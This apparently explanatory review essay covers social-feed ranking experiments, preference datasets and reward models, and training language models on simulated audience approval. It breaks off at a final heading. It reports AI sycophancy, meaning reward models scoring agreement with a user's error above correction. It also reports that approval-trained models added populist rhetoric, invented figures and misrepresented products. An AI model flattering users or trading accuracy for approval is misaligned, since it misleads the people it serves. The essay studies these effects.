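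In the main experiment, the engagement-ranked feed had roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% probably describes outrage alone. Bluesky was also growing rapidly, and newer members expressed somewhat more outrage. Random assignment means this growth can't explain the difference between the feeds, but it may help explain why the difference widened.

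The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight describes the diversified feed as turning down the loudest accounts without moderating content, but the published formula penalises toxic political posts. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of limiting prolific users from that of the toxicity classifier.

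The diversified feed failed to increase constructive content and contained slightly less of it than the engagement feed, although its formula rewarded constructiveness. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, which engagement ranking amplified. The super-posters also wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than other users, so limiting these users removed some of both.

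Participants' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Hardly any of them engaged with toxic or outraged posts, so the popularity of those posts came largely from a small group of other users. The mathematical models assume this kind of unequal participation. Most participants saw more outrage because of other users' reactions.

The researchers also compared posts from outside each user's network, which reached the feed through popularity across Bluesky, with posts from accounts the user followed. At its peak, the toxic share was 15.8% among outside posts and 10.0% among posts from followed accounts, and the gap remained throughout the study. This is some of the closest field evidence on pooled and personal signals, and it suggests that platform-wide popularity favours toxicity more than personal signals do. But users may avoid following toxic accounts, so the gap doesn't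 isolate the effect of pooling.

Despite seeing more toxic posts, users of the engagement feed rated other people's acceptance of toxic posting about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale before the election than users of the chronological feed did. Brady suggests that toxic posts often appear alongside angry objections, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. But users of the engagement feed perceived more dislike of opponents on their own side than users of the chronological feed did. Bluesky's users lean left. Of the 1,834 people who logged into the feeds, 1,475 completed the study, and dropout did not differ significantly between groups.

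### Likes, replies and personal values

A reaction to a post doesn't always express approval. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied which reactions match what people say they care about. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed, and measured which posts X's ranking favoured.

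The researchers compared rankings of the 19 values using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. The values in posts available from followed accounts correlated moderately with users' own values, at 0.30. The values that X's ranking amplified correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

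Users' likes and reposts correlated with their values, at between 0.22 and 0.41 across the two parties. Replies barely correlated with them, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* summarises the study as showing that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the study's data on likes and reposts don't fit that summary.

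Replies made up 6.8% of the reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction counted the same as a like, replies would account for about two-thirds of the total weight. Arguments could then be the main influence on the ranking, even though most reactions were friendly. Epstein and colleagues propose this explanation for the mismatch but did not test it causally, and their data on personal reactions contain only 961 events from 149 people.

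They also compared each person's own likes and reposts with the totals that posts received across the platform. The totals matched individual users' values less well, partly because strangers' combined choices will rarely fit a person as well as her own. But the totals also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so pooling gave more influence to whichever values attracted the most reactions, rather than producing a neutral average of X's users.

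### Why switching off X's feed did not reverse its effect

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feed changes its readers' opinions. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks of summer 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. About a quarter of the 4,965 people in their main sample had used the chronological feed before, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

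Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who were switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41% viewed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively, compared with 33%. Party identification and hostility between parties did not measurably change.

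Switching off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on any of these attitudes among people who started on it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. People newly exposed to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those accounts remained in their chronological feeds. With the algorithm off, the share of posts from conservative accounts that these participants would see was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched it on.

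This may also explain why the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on attitudes. They switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it, and those people may have kept following accounts it had led them to. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control. Only about 1,200 participants began on that feed, and opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents.

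The algorithm raised the conservative share of political content from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Among posts by activists, however, it favoured each reader's own side. The same feed can therefore have both a tilt shared by all readers and one that depends on the reader. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the platform introduced it in 2016, before Elon Musk's takeover. Both findings concern a single platform, so they don't show that engagement ranking generally favours conservatives.

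### Alternative rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether different rankings could reduce hostility without driving users away. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

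- One raised posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Another raised the same posts and also lowered insults and moral outrage.
- A version called Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- A fourth version replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the two parties.
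- The last added news from credible sources with a range of political views.

Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues equate this to reversing two and a half years of the average increase in American polarisation. Participants became warmer toward the other party but also cooler toward their own.

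Only two alternatives had statistically significant effects on their own: adding news, and raising constructive posts while lowering hostile ones. Diverse Approval, the alternative closest to rewarding agreement across camps, had an estimated effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. It used a language model's guess about what two average partisans would like instead of votes from real partisans, so its result is weak evidence of how well actual cross-party approval would work.

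Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, unlike the Bluesky users who enjoyed their diversified feed more. Experiences worsened most with the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes, both of which could show people unfamiliar accounts they hadn't chosen to follow.

The psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Another algorithm is possible* that because all five alternatives reduced hostility, existing feeds are probably polarising by default and most alternatives would improve on them. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the five don't represent alternatives in general. Four were designed to reduce polarisation, and an earlier study of news subscriptions had given the researchers reason to expect the same of the fifth. The trial couldn't alter feeds on phones, where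 most people use social media, so the same rankings might have larger effects if a platform adopted them.

### What likes teach and how votes spread

Feedback on social media can also change what people write. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. In two experiments, 240 people chose posts on a simulated network, and the results supported the explanation that feedback caused the change. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, people's behaviour depended less on feedback.

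This is compatible with the Bluesky result, because that experiment changed what people read, whereas the 2021 study concerned the rewards they received for what they wrote. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* also supports the idea that people learn from these rewards. Models of reward learning fitted the timing of people's posts across four large datasets, and an experiment that varied the rate of likes changed how quickly people posted. This evidence concerns how often people post, not whether their opinions change.

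Votes also influence other voters. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment on a news site where users rated one another's comments. They randomly gave each of about 100,000 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. One artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by an average of 25%, an effect researchers call herding. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it with upvotes.

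The herding was clear for comments on politics but not for those on economics or general news. Some of the votes on a political comment may therefore not be independent judgments. Suppose two equally good comments on rent caps appear together and one receives an early upvote by chance. If later readers follow that vote, a developer who turns the scores into a preference pair will record a preference that came from chance rather than quality. The Reddit dataset in which preferred comments had to be newer than their rivals removes the advantage of being posted first, but not the effect of a chance early vote.

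Developers can reduce herding by hiding scores until people have voted. Paid raters who judge replies separately don't see each other's choices, and neither do users who give a thumbs-up in a private chat. Visible votes on public posts can influence later voters, so a larger audience isn't necessarily more reliable.

### From ranked feeds to trained models

The most important difference is that a feed selects from existing posts, while a language model writes new text. A model rewarded for angry replies can write one to every question, and further training can make them angrier. The field studies may therefore understate how far training on audience feedback could shift a model.

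A language model's ability to write new text could also make drift less severe. If users wanted civil arguments from their opponents but the feed contained none, ranking existing posts couldn't supply them, but a language model could write them. The echo-chamber effect that Milli and colleagues found may partly reflect this shortage, so it doesn't show that people would always reject opposing views from a chatbot.

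Feeds also combine pooled feedback with individual feedback. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of reaction for each user, and the Bluesky engagement feed matched globally popular posts to each person's past likes. Such feeds can show a landlord and a tenant different posts, unlike a system that gives everyone the same answer. When a personalised feed becomes more partisan, the cause may be the crowd's reactions, the reader's own habits or both. The Bluesky comparison of network sources and the X comparison of personal and total reactions help somewhat to separate these causes, but no study here varied pooling alone.

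The kind of reaction used in training also matters. A thumbs-up in a chat is closer to a like than to a reply, so the X results give little reason to expect that training on it would reward a chatbot for provoking arguments. Training on how long a conversation lasts or how many messages a user sends would be closer to engagement ranking. It could reward a chatbot for provoking a landlord into defending himself, even if he disliked the exchange.

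Paid raters make deliberate judgments, so their choices are closer to stated preferences. The Twitter simulation suggests that such judgments would reward less anger than clicks do. The simulation's tilt toward the reader's own side depended on giving each user a separate feed, which a pool of raters judging one reply for everybody can't reproduce. Users who rate replies in their own chats are a closer parallel, where approval can reward both a pleasant tone and agreement.

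Most of these experiments also measured what people saw or came to believe, not how an author's positions changed under reward. The 2021 study of outrage comes closer, but people who receive likes are also restrained by their convictions, friends and reputations. The same reward could move a language model further, because only its starting tendencies and any penalties the developer adds restrain it during training. Researchers have tested this more directly by training models on the reactions of simulated audiences.

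## What preference datasets and reward models reward

Pooling feedback from people who disagree could protect a model against sycophancy, depending on what the prompts reveal about users' opinions. For example, if half the users want to hear that rent caps work and the other half want to hear that they don't, their preferences might cancel out.

Suppose 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning users each ask a chatbot about rent caps, state their own view in the prompt, and compare two replies, one supporting a cap and one opposing it. All the left-leaning users prefer the supporting reply, and all the right-leaning users prefer the opposing one. A reward model can fit all 100 comparisons by scoring a reply higher when it agrees with the user. Balancing the two groups doesn't weaken this pattern, because both groups supply examples of it.

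If the prompts don't reveal which side a user is on, the two partisan replies win 50 comparisons each and get equal scores. A compromise reply that all 100 users rank second ties with each partisan reply, because the 50 users on that side prefer their own reply and the other 50 prefer the compromise. The Borda ranking puts the compromise ahead only if the pool also contains moderates who like it best.

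Raters with no stake in the question can produce the same rule for a different reason. A hired rater who doesn't care about rent caps may still find a reply rude if it contradicts the user. So it matters how often people choose the more agreeable reply, and for what kinds of claims.

### How often people choose the more agreeable reply

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three public datasets. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's early work with crowdworkers, and the Chatbot Arena data are votes by the site's visitors. Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), records how people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four replies.

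The Meta researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the roughly 41,800 in which a user made at least one claim. A language model rated how well supported each claim was and placed each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

One example used to check this grader involves a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould until her daughter fell ill. The tenant plans to ruin his ratings by posting from multiple accounts. An agreeable reply endorses the plan, while a better one sympathises but distinguishes an honest review from a campaign of fake ones.

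The main measure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The table also gives the equivalent gap for each of two errors, agreeing with a claim that needed correction and challenging a sound one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
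| Agreeableness, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Agreeableness, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Agreeableness, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unwarranted agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Unwarranted challenge | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

When two replies differed in how agreeable they were, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Ties, where both replies were equally agreeable, were the most common result.

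Much of this preference was reasonable, since a reply should agree with a true claim. The gap for unwarranted agreement was only about 2 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and Arena voters' dislike of unwarranted challenges was about twice as strong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

Contested claims matter most for political opinions, because a question such as whether a city should cap rents is closer to a contested claim than to a false one. On contested moral claims, people in all three datasets tended to prefer agreement. The tendency was stronger when users seemed closed to disagreement, as would a landlord who announces that rent caps are a disaster and invites no debate. On contested claims of every kind, the gap in favor of agreement among such users was about 19 points in both HH-RLHF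 and Arena, and 6 in Community Alignment.

The grading is uncertain. Two other language models regraded the replies, and pairs of graders gave the same verdict (that one reply was more agreeable, or that neither was) only 54% to 61% of the time. One of the two new graders found a larger gap in Arena than in HH-RLHF, so the difference between those two datasets may not mean much. Community Alignment had the smallest gap under every grader, at 1.5 to 3.4 points.

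### Whether the rater's role explains the difference

Arena and Community Alignment differ most on invalid moral claims, where the gap is +23.4 in Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters have different roles in the two datasets. Arena voters pick the answer they personally like to a prompt they typed, while Community Alignment annotators take part in a study of diverse values and may judge more deliberately. Many of these annotators also rated replies to prompts they hadn't written, since ten or more people rated the same replies for over 2,500 prompts.

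This would fit the two-group example, because a voter who wrote the prompt has revealed something about herself and also judges the reply. HH-RLHF complicates the explanation. Its crowdworkers chose replies as if they had made the requests themselves, and their overall gap resembles Arena's, but their gap on invalid moral claims was only +3.4, much closer to Community Alignment's. This suggests that taking the user's role isn't always enough to produce a strong preference for agreement.

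The datasets also differ in other ways:

- **Replies.** Arena usually compares two different models, so the more agreeable reply may also come from the better model. Community Alignment's replies came from a method designed to make them express different values.
- **Topics.** About 37% of the Community Alignment examples involved users' beliefs about themselves, compared with 10% in Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF.
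- **Users.** Arena had the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement. When its users invited criticism of an invalid claim, they slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, by 3.5 points.

Language probably isn't the reason, because the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points. The dataset's overall gap is small, but it varies by type of claim. American annotators preferred agreement on invalid factual claims by 10.1 points and disfavoured it on contested claims about the user by 14.2 points, though these figures come from small samples of about 125 and 90 choices. To isolate the rater's role, researchers would need to have the people who wrote the prompts and a group of bystanders judge identical replies.

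### When a reward model favours agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which a reward model's scores make a language model more sycophantic.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the starting model's possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. The mean gap is the average reward of the agreeing replies minus the average reward of the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that weak optimisation makes agreement more common if this gap is positive. For small β, the measure of optimisation strength used earlier, the change is approximately

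change in share of agreeing replies ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × mean gap

where p is the share of replies that agreed before training. With β = 0.2 and a gap of 0.5, a model that agreed 20% of the time would do so about 1.6 percentage points more often. A model that agreed 1% of the time would change by only 0.1 points, because it writes so few agreeing replies for training to reinforce.

Under stronger optimisation, a few replies with very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose a model agrees half the time and corrects the user otherwise. Every correcting reply scores 0.5, while 99 in 100 agreeing replies score 0 and one scores 5. Agreeing replies therefore score 0.45 less on average, and under weak optimisation (β = 0.1) agreement falls slightly, to 49%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), it rises to 60% because training greatly increases the probability of the rare reply that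 scores 5. A developer who checked only average scores would not expect agreement to rise.

The mean gap depends in turn on how raters choose between agreeing and correcting replies. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices exactly, the gap is positive when the average log-odds of choosing agreement are positive. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of raters who prefer the agreeing reply to those who don't, so lopsided votes count heavily in the average.

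For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% do in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative, so the reward model slightly favours correction. A count of how often people prefer the agreeable reply, like the one in the Meta study, is therefore not enough to predict whether a reward model will favour agreement or correction.

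Shapira and colleagues also point out that the gap can be positive for prompts on both sides of the same issue. This happens in the two-group example, where the reward model favours agreement without favouring either camp.

To measure how often reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction, researchers took factual questions from public benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies under instructions to endorse the user's error and 64 under instructions to correct it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

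They also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. A chat model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. With more candidates, the chosen reply endorsed the user's error more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. The researchers had measured the gaps on another model's replies, so the gaps were also predictive for new replies.

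The 30–40% figure is harder to apply to ordinary use. The theory concerns replies that the starting model would write by itself, but the researchers asked for equal numbers of agreeing and correcting replies. The prompts were also about facts, not politics.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The Meta study's weak preference for agreement is compatible with the other study's frequent rewards for error, because their percentages measure different things. The 10.6-point gap in HH-RLHF is a net difference across comparisons, most of which didn't involve a false claim. The 30–40% is the share of prompts on which the reward models rewarded error, in a set chosen because the user was wrong. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts in that set, which is consistent with a weak or localised preference for agreement among raters.

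A reward model can also generalise too broadly. If people often prefer agreement with true claims, it may learn to reward agreement whether or not the claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) supports the general idea with evidence that preference models often rely on superficial features more than the human choices in their training data justify. A small preference in the data could therefore become a larger one in the model's scores.

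The two papers do differ in emphasis. Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy mainly as a product of what raters prefer, and conjecture that it will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. Arena's result on invalid moral claims fits that conjecture, while HH-RLHF's fits it less well. Neither paper tests it directly, because neither trained reward models on data that differed only in who did the judging. (The Meta researchers did find that showing a finished model a profile of its user increased unwarranted agreement, but that is a separate effect from the preference data.)

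### Whose opinions reward models match

A reward model can influence the opinions a language model expresses by rewarding agreement with the user, or by favouring one answer to a political question regardless of who asks.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with American survey respondents. For each of 493 opinion questions, Elle had the reward models score every possible answer and converted the scores into percentages, as if they were the shares of a population choosing each answer. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

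The models varied widely in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order. People from the American South with less formal education were among the best matched, while those with more extreme political ideologies were less well matched. At first sight, this supports the prediction that pooling feedback favours the middle.

However, the measure can produce that pattern even if a reward model has no moderate opinions. Suppose a question has four answers running from strong support to strong opposition, and a reward model scores them all equally. Elle's method treats the model as a population with 25% choosing each answer. Its match with a group divided evenly between the two middle answers would be 0.83, but its match with a group that has 70% at one end, 20% at the next answer and 10% at the one after would be only 0.63. A reward model that barely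 distinguished between the answers would therefore seem closer to moderates.

The models are also old, since Elle ran them in 2024, and human ratings weren't the only influence on them. Starling, one of the seven, came from a project that used AI feedback. Some of a reward model's leanings also come from the language model it is built on, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) states. Elle's results show what these reward models favoured but can't show that pooling ratings caused it.

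Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to represent, for instance by adding a description of a person's age, income or politics. Most of the models matched the groups better without the description. This doesn't contradict the finding that reward models can favour agreement with a stated belief, because a demographic label may be a weaker clue than an explicit opinion.

The set of replies people choose from can limit what a reward model learns about their opinions. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies to everyday requests. The replies expressed different values, such as favouring religious tradition over secular reasoning, or individual freedom over physical and economic security. People's choices centred on balanced replies but spread widely toward all of these values. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English,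 nearly all their replies leaned toward secular reasoning and individual freedom. These replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.

In ordinary data collection, raters might never see replies that reflect certain values. A set of four replies from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. If all four replies to a grieving user are secular, a religious rater can't show that she would have preferred a religious one. The reward model will then learn which secular reply people like best, and the developer may mistake this for a general preference for secular replies.

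### Whether finished models are centrist or partisan

Studies of finished language models give conflicting answers, partly because they offer the models different choices.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians and voters. When asked to vote on bills as members of Congress, the models mostly fell between the two parties on the main partisan scale. Every model fell on the Democratic side when answering 46 survey questions as a voter. The difference partly reflects the comparison group, since Congress is more polarised than the public.

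A model can also seem moderate on average while taking strong positions on particular issues. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the models' apparent moderation to partisan positions that offset one another, though the offset is uneven. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

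The researchers then compared three models before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In the 2022 survey, two of the three raw models were near the political centre and one already leaned Democratic. After training, all three were close to the average strong Democrat. This is evidence that the training moved their opinions toward one side rather than the middle. But that training includes imitating written examples as well as learning from human preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The raw models also gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which places a model at the centre even if none of its answers is moderate.

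*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that a model's apparent politics can change when it faces a specific decision. On a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, 66 models were left of the centre of parliament. Barmettler then gave leading models official summaries of 48 national referenda and asked them to vote yes or no. The eight models that answered often enough to analyse had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party The Centre on the questionnaire, but they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats on the referenda.

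Some of this apparent centrism may be caution about change. Grok voted no on 94% of the referenda and Mistral on 83%, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A voter who rejects proposals from both sides can look centrist without holding centrist views. The two tests also used different benchmarks. One compared the models with individual politicians' answers on a four-step scale, and the other compared them with parties' official yes-or-no recommendations.

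GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 47 of the 48 referenda. The prompts included the date of each vote, so some of these answers may reflect recall of the results rather than agreement with the Swiss majority.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the chatbot than among people without access.

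This is the clearest case of movement toward a bland middle, but the study randomized only access to the chatbot. The 27 or so heavy users chose to rely on it, and they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The essay question also wasn't political.

Abdulhai and colleagues found neutrality in their first experiment, but a second experiment in the same paper found a shared opinion on a different subject, self-driving cars. They asked three models to edit 86 essays about the cars that students had written in 2021, and the edits tended to move the essays toward supporting them. One essay argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked only to correct the grammar changed this to say that the country wasn't ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

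These findings are compatible if the answer format matters. The voter survey required a one-word answer such as "support" or "oppose", which ruled out compromise and made even a slight lean appear as a position. An essay allows a balanced discussion. In the rent-cap calculations, too, the same raters can favour a compromise when one is available and the majority's side when it isn't. The referenda fit this explanation less well, because they also forced a choice but produced centrist votes. However, a no vote in a referendum often means keeping things as they are.

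### Neutrality that doesn't come from raters

Companies can also train for neutrality directly, so even a consistently neutral model wouldn't prove that pooled feedback favours the middle. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) demonstrates one method, in which an AI judge compares the model's reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply generated for the same topic. The judge scores the model's reply from 1 to 5 by where it falls between the two, and the midpoint gets the highest reward. The judge also scores helpfulness, and an unhelpful reply gets no reward, which discourages the model from avoiding the question.

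The method rewards a balanced reply even if no rater likes it. If 60 of 100 people preferred a firm yes on rent caps, it would still reward the midpoint. A company could combine such a reward with ordinary human feedback, and the finished model's answers wouldn't show how much each had contributed. Evidence of partisanship is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a leftward shift could come from raters, the examples the model imitated or the developer's own rules. To separate these influences, researchers have to train copies of the same model and change only the feedback.

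## Training experiments with audiences

Two research teams have trained models on the choices of simulated audiences and measured what changed. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on feedback that differed only in the simulated users' politics. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) compared models before and after training them to win over a single audience. Both experiments can show how a model responds to a given pattern of approval, but they rely on assumptions about what real people would approve of.

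### Training a model to win votes and likes

El and Zou gave models three tasks: writing a sales pitch for a product, a campaign statement for a political candidate and a social media post about a news article. The source material came from Amazon listings, biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which each have about 8 billion parameters. Training had four steps:

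1. The model reads a source and writes two messages. Its instructions ask it to win customers, votes or likes while staying faithful to the source.
2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, plays 20 characters, one of whom is recognisably Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character reads both messages, comments on them and picks one.
3. The researchers keep the message that most of the characters chose and discard the other.
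4. They train the model to write messages like the one they kept. In a second version of the experiment, the model also learns to predict the characters' comments, which give it the audience's reasons as well as its choice.

This is audience feedback, because all 20 characters judge the same two messages. But every character has to choose one, whereas most readers of a public post don't react. In the mathematical model of engagement ranking, opinions drifted toward the extremes because partisans reacted more often than moderates. That can't happen here, so any drift must come from the characters' preferences or from the training process.

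### What changed after training

The trained models beat their untrained versions by modest margins. Qwen did best on social media, where the version trained on choices and reasons won 57.5% of contests. In sales it hardly improved, winning 50.1% when trained on choices alone and 50.5% when trained on choices and reasons.

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

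| Problem | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, choices | Qwen, choices and reasons | Llama, untrained | Llama, choices | Llama, choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| "Disinformation" in campaigns | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
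| "Disinformation" on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training but was still higher than Qwen's.

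"Disinformation" also has an unusual meaning here. A message counted as disinformation only if it contained a number or other quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. This check would also flag a correct figure that the model knew from elsewhere, but would miss a false statement that contained no numbers.

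The results on populism are more relevant to political opinion. The check flagged charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken", and the share of Qwen's statements it flagged rose from 26.7% to about 30% after training, or roughly 34 more statements in 1,024. In one example, the model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training and as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterward.

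The statement became more hostile to the other side, which is opinion drift in tone. But the model was writing on behalf of a candidate whose biography it had read, so the experiment can't show whether the model would answer a voter's question about rent caps any differently.

### How firm the results are

Some of the comparisons in the paper's abstract combine results from different models. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain came from Llama trained on choices and reasons, but the two increases came from Qwen trained on choices alone, which gained only 2.4 percentage points in vote share. The sales figures both come from Llama but from different training methods. Only the social media figures all come from one trained model. The abstract that El and Zou presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has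 the same figures.

Qwen's sales pitches also complicate the claim that models gain approval by behaving worse. When Qwen was trained on choices alone, it won almost no extra contests, but its rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half, which amounted to about five more pitches in 1,024.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist rhetoric rose again, from 23.9% to 29.8% in Qwen trained on choices alone and from 20.9% to 24.4% in Llama trained on choices and reasons. Misrepresentation in sales also rose, from a low base. Disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Disinformation on social media rose in only one of the four trained models.

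Comparing the two sets of results also gives a rough idea of the noise. The untrained models never encounter an audience, so their rates should match in both sets, but untrained Qwen's populism rate was 26.7% in one and 23.9% in the other. Differences of two or three points can apparently arise without any training, perhaps because the researchers generated new messages. Each reported rate comes from three runs, but these repeated only the check, so they don't measure this variation. The rise in populism is convincing mainly because it occurred in both models, with both training methods and both audiences.

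The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 88. That is good agreement, but the sample contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so the check is a less reliable guide to the error rate for problems that GPT-4o found in only one or two messages per hundred.

El and Zou also didn't train any model on the choices of a single character, so their experiment can't show whether pooling judgments reduced or increased the drift. Even a comparison with such a model might reveal little, because GPT-4o mini played every character, so the 20 votes may reflect one model's preferences more than those of 20 different people.

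A control trained on randomly selected messages would also have helped, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour regardless of which messages the audience prefers. For example, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that language models became less truthful after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Models trained on the same amount of Reddit text showed a similar decline, so the effect wasn't specific to Moltbook.

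### Whether simulated readers choose like real ones

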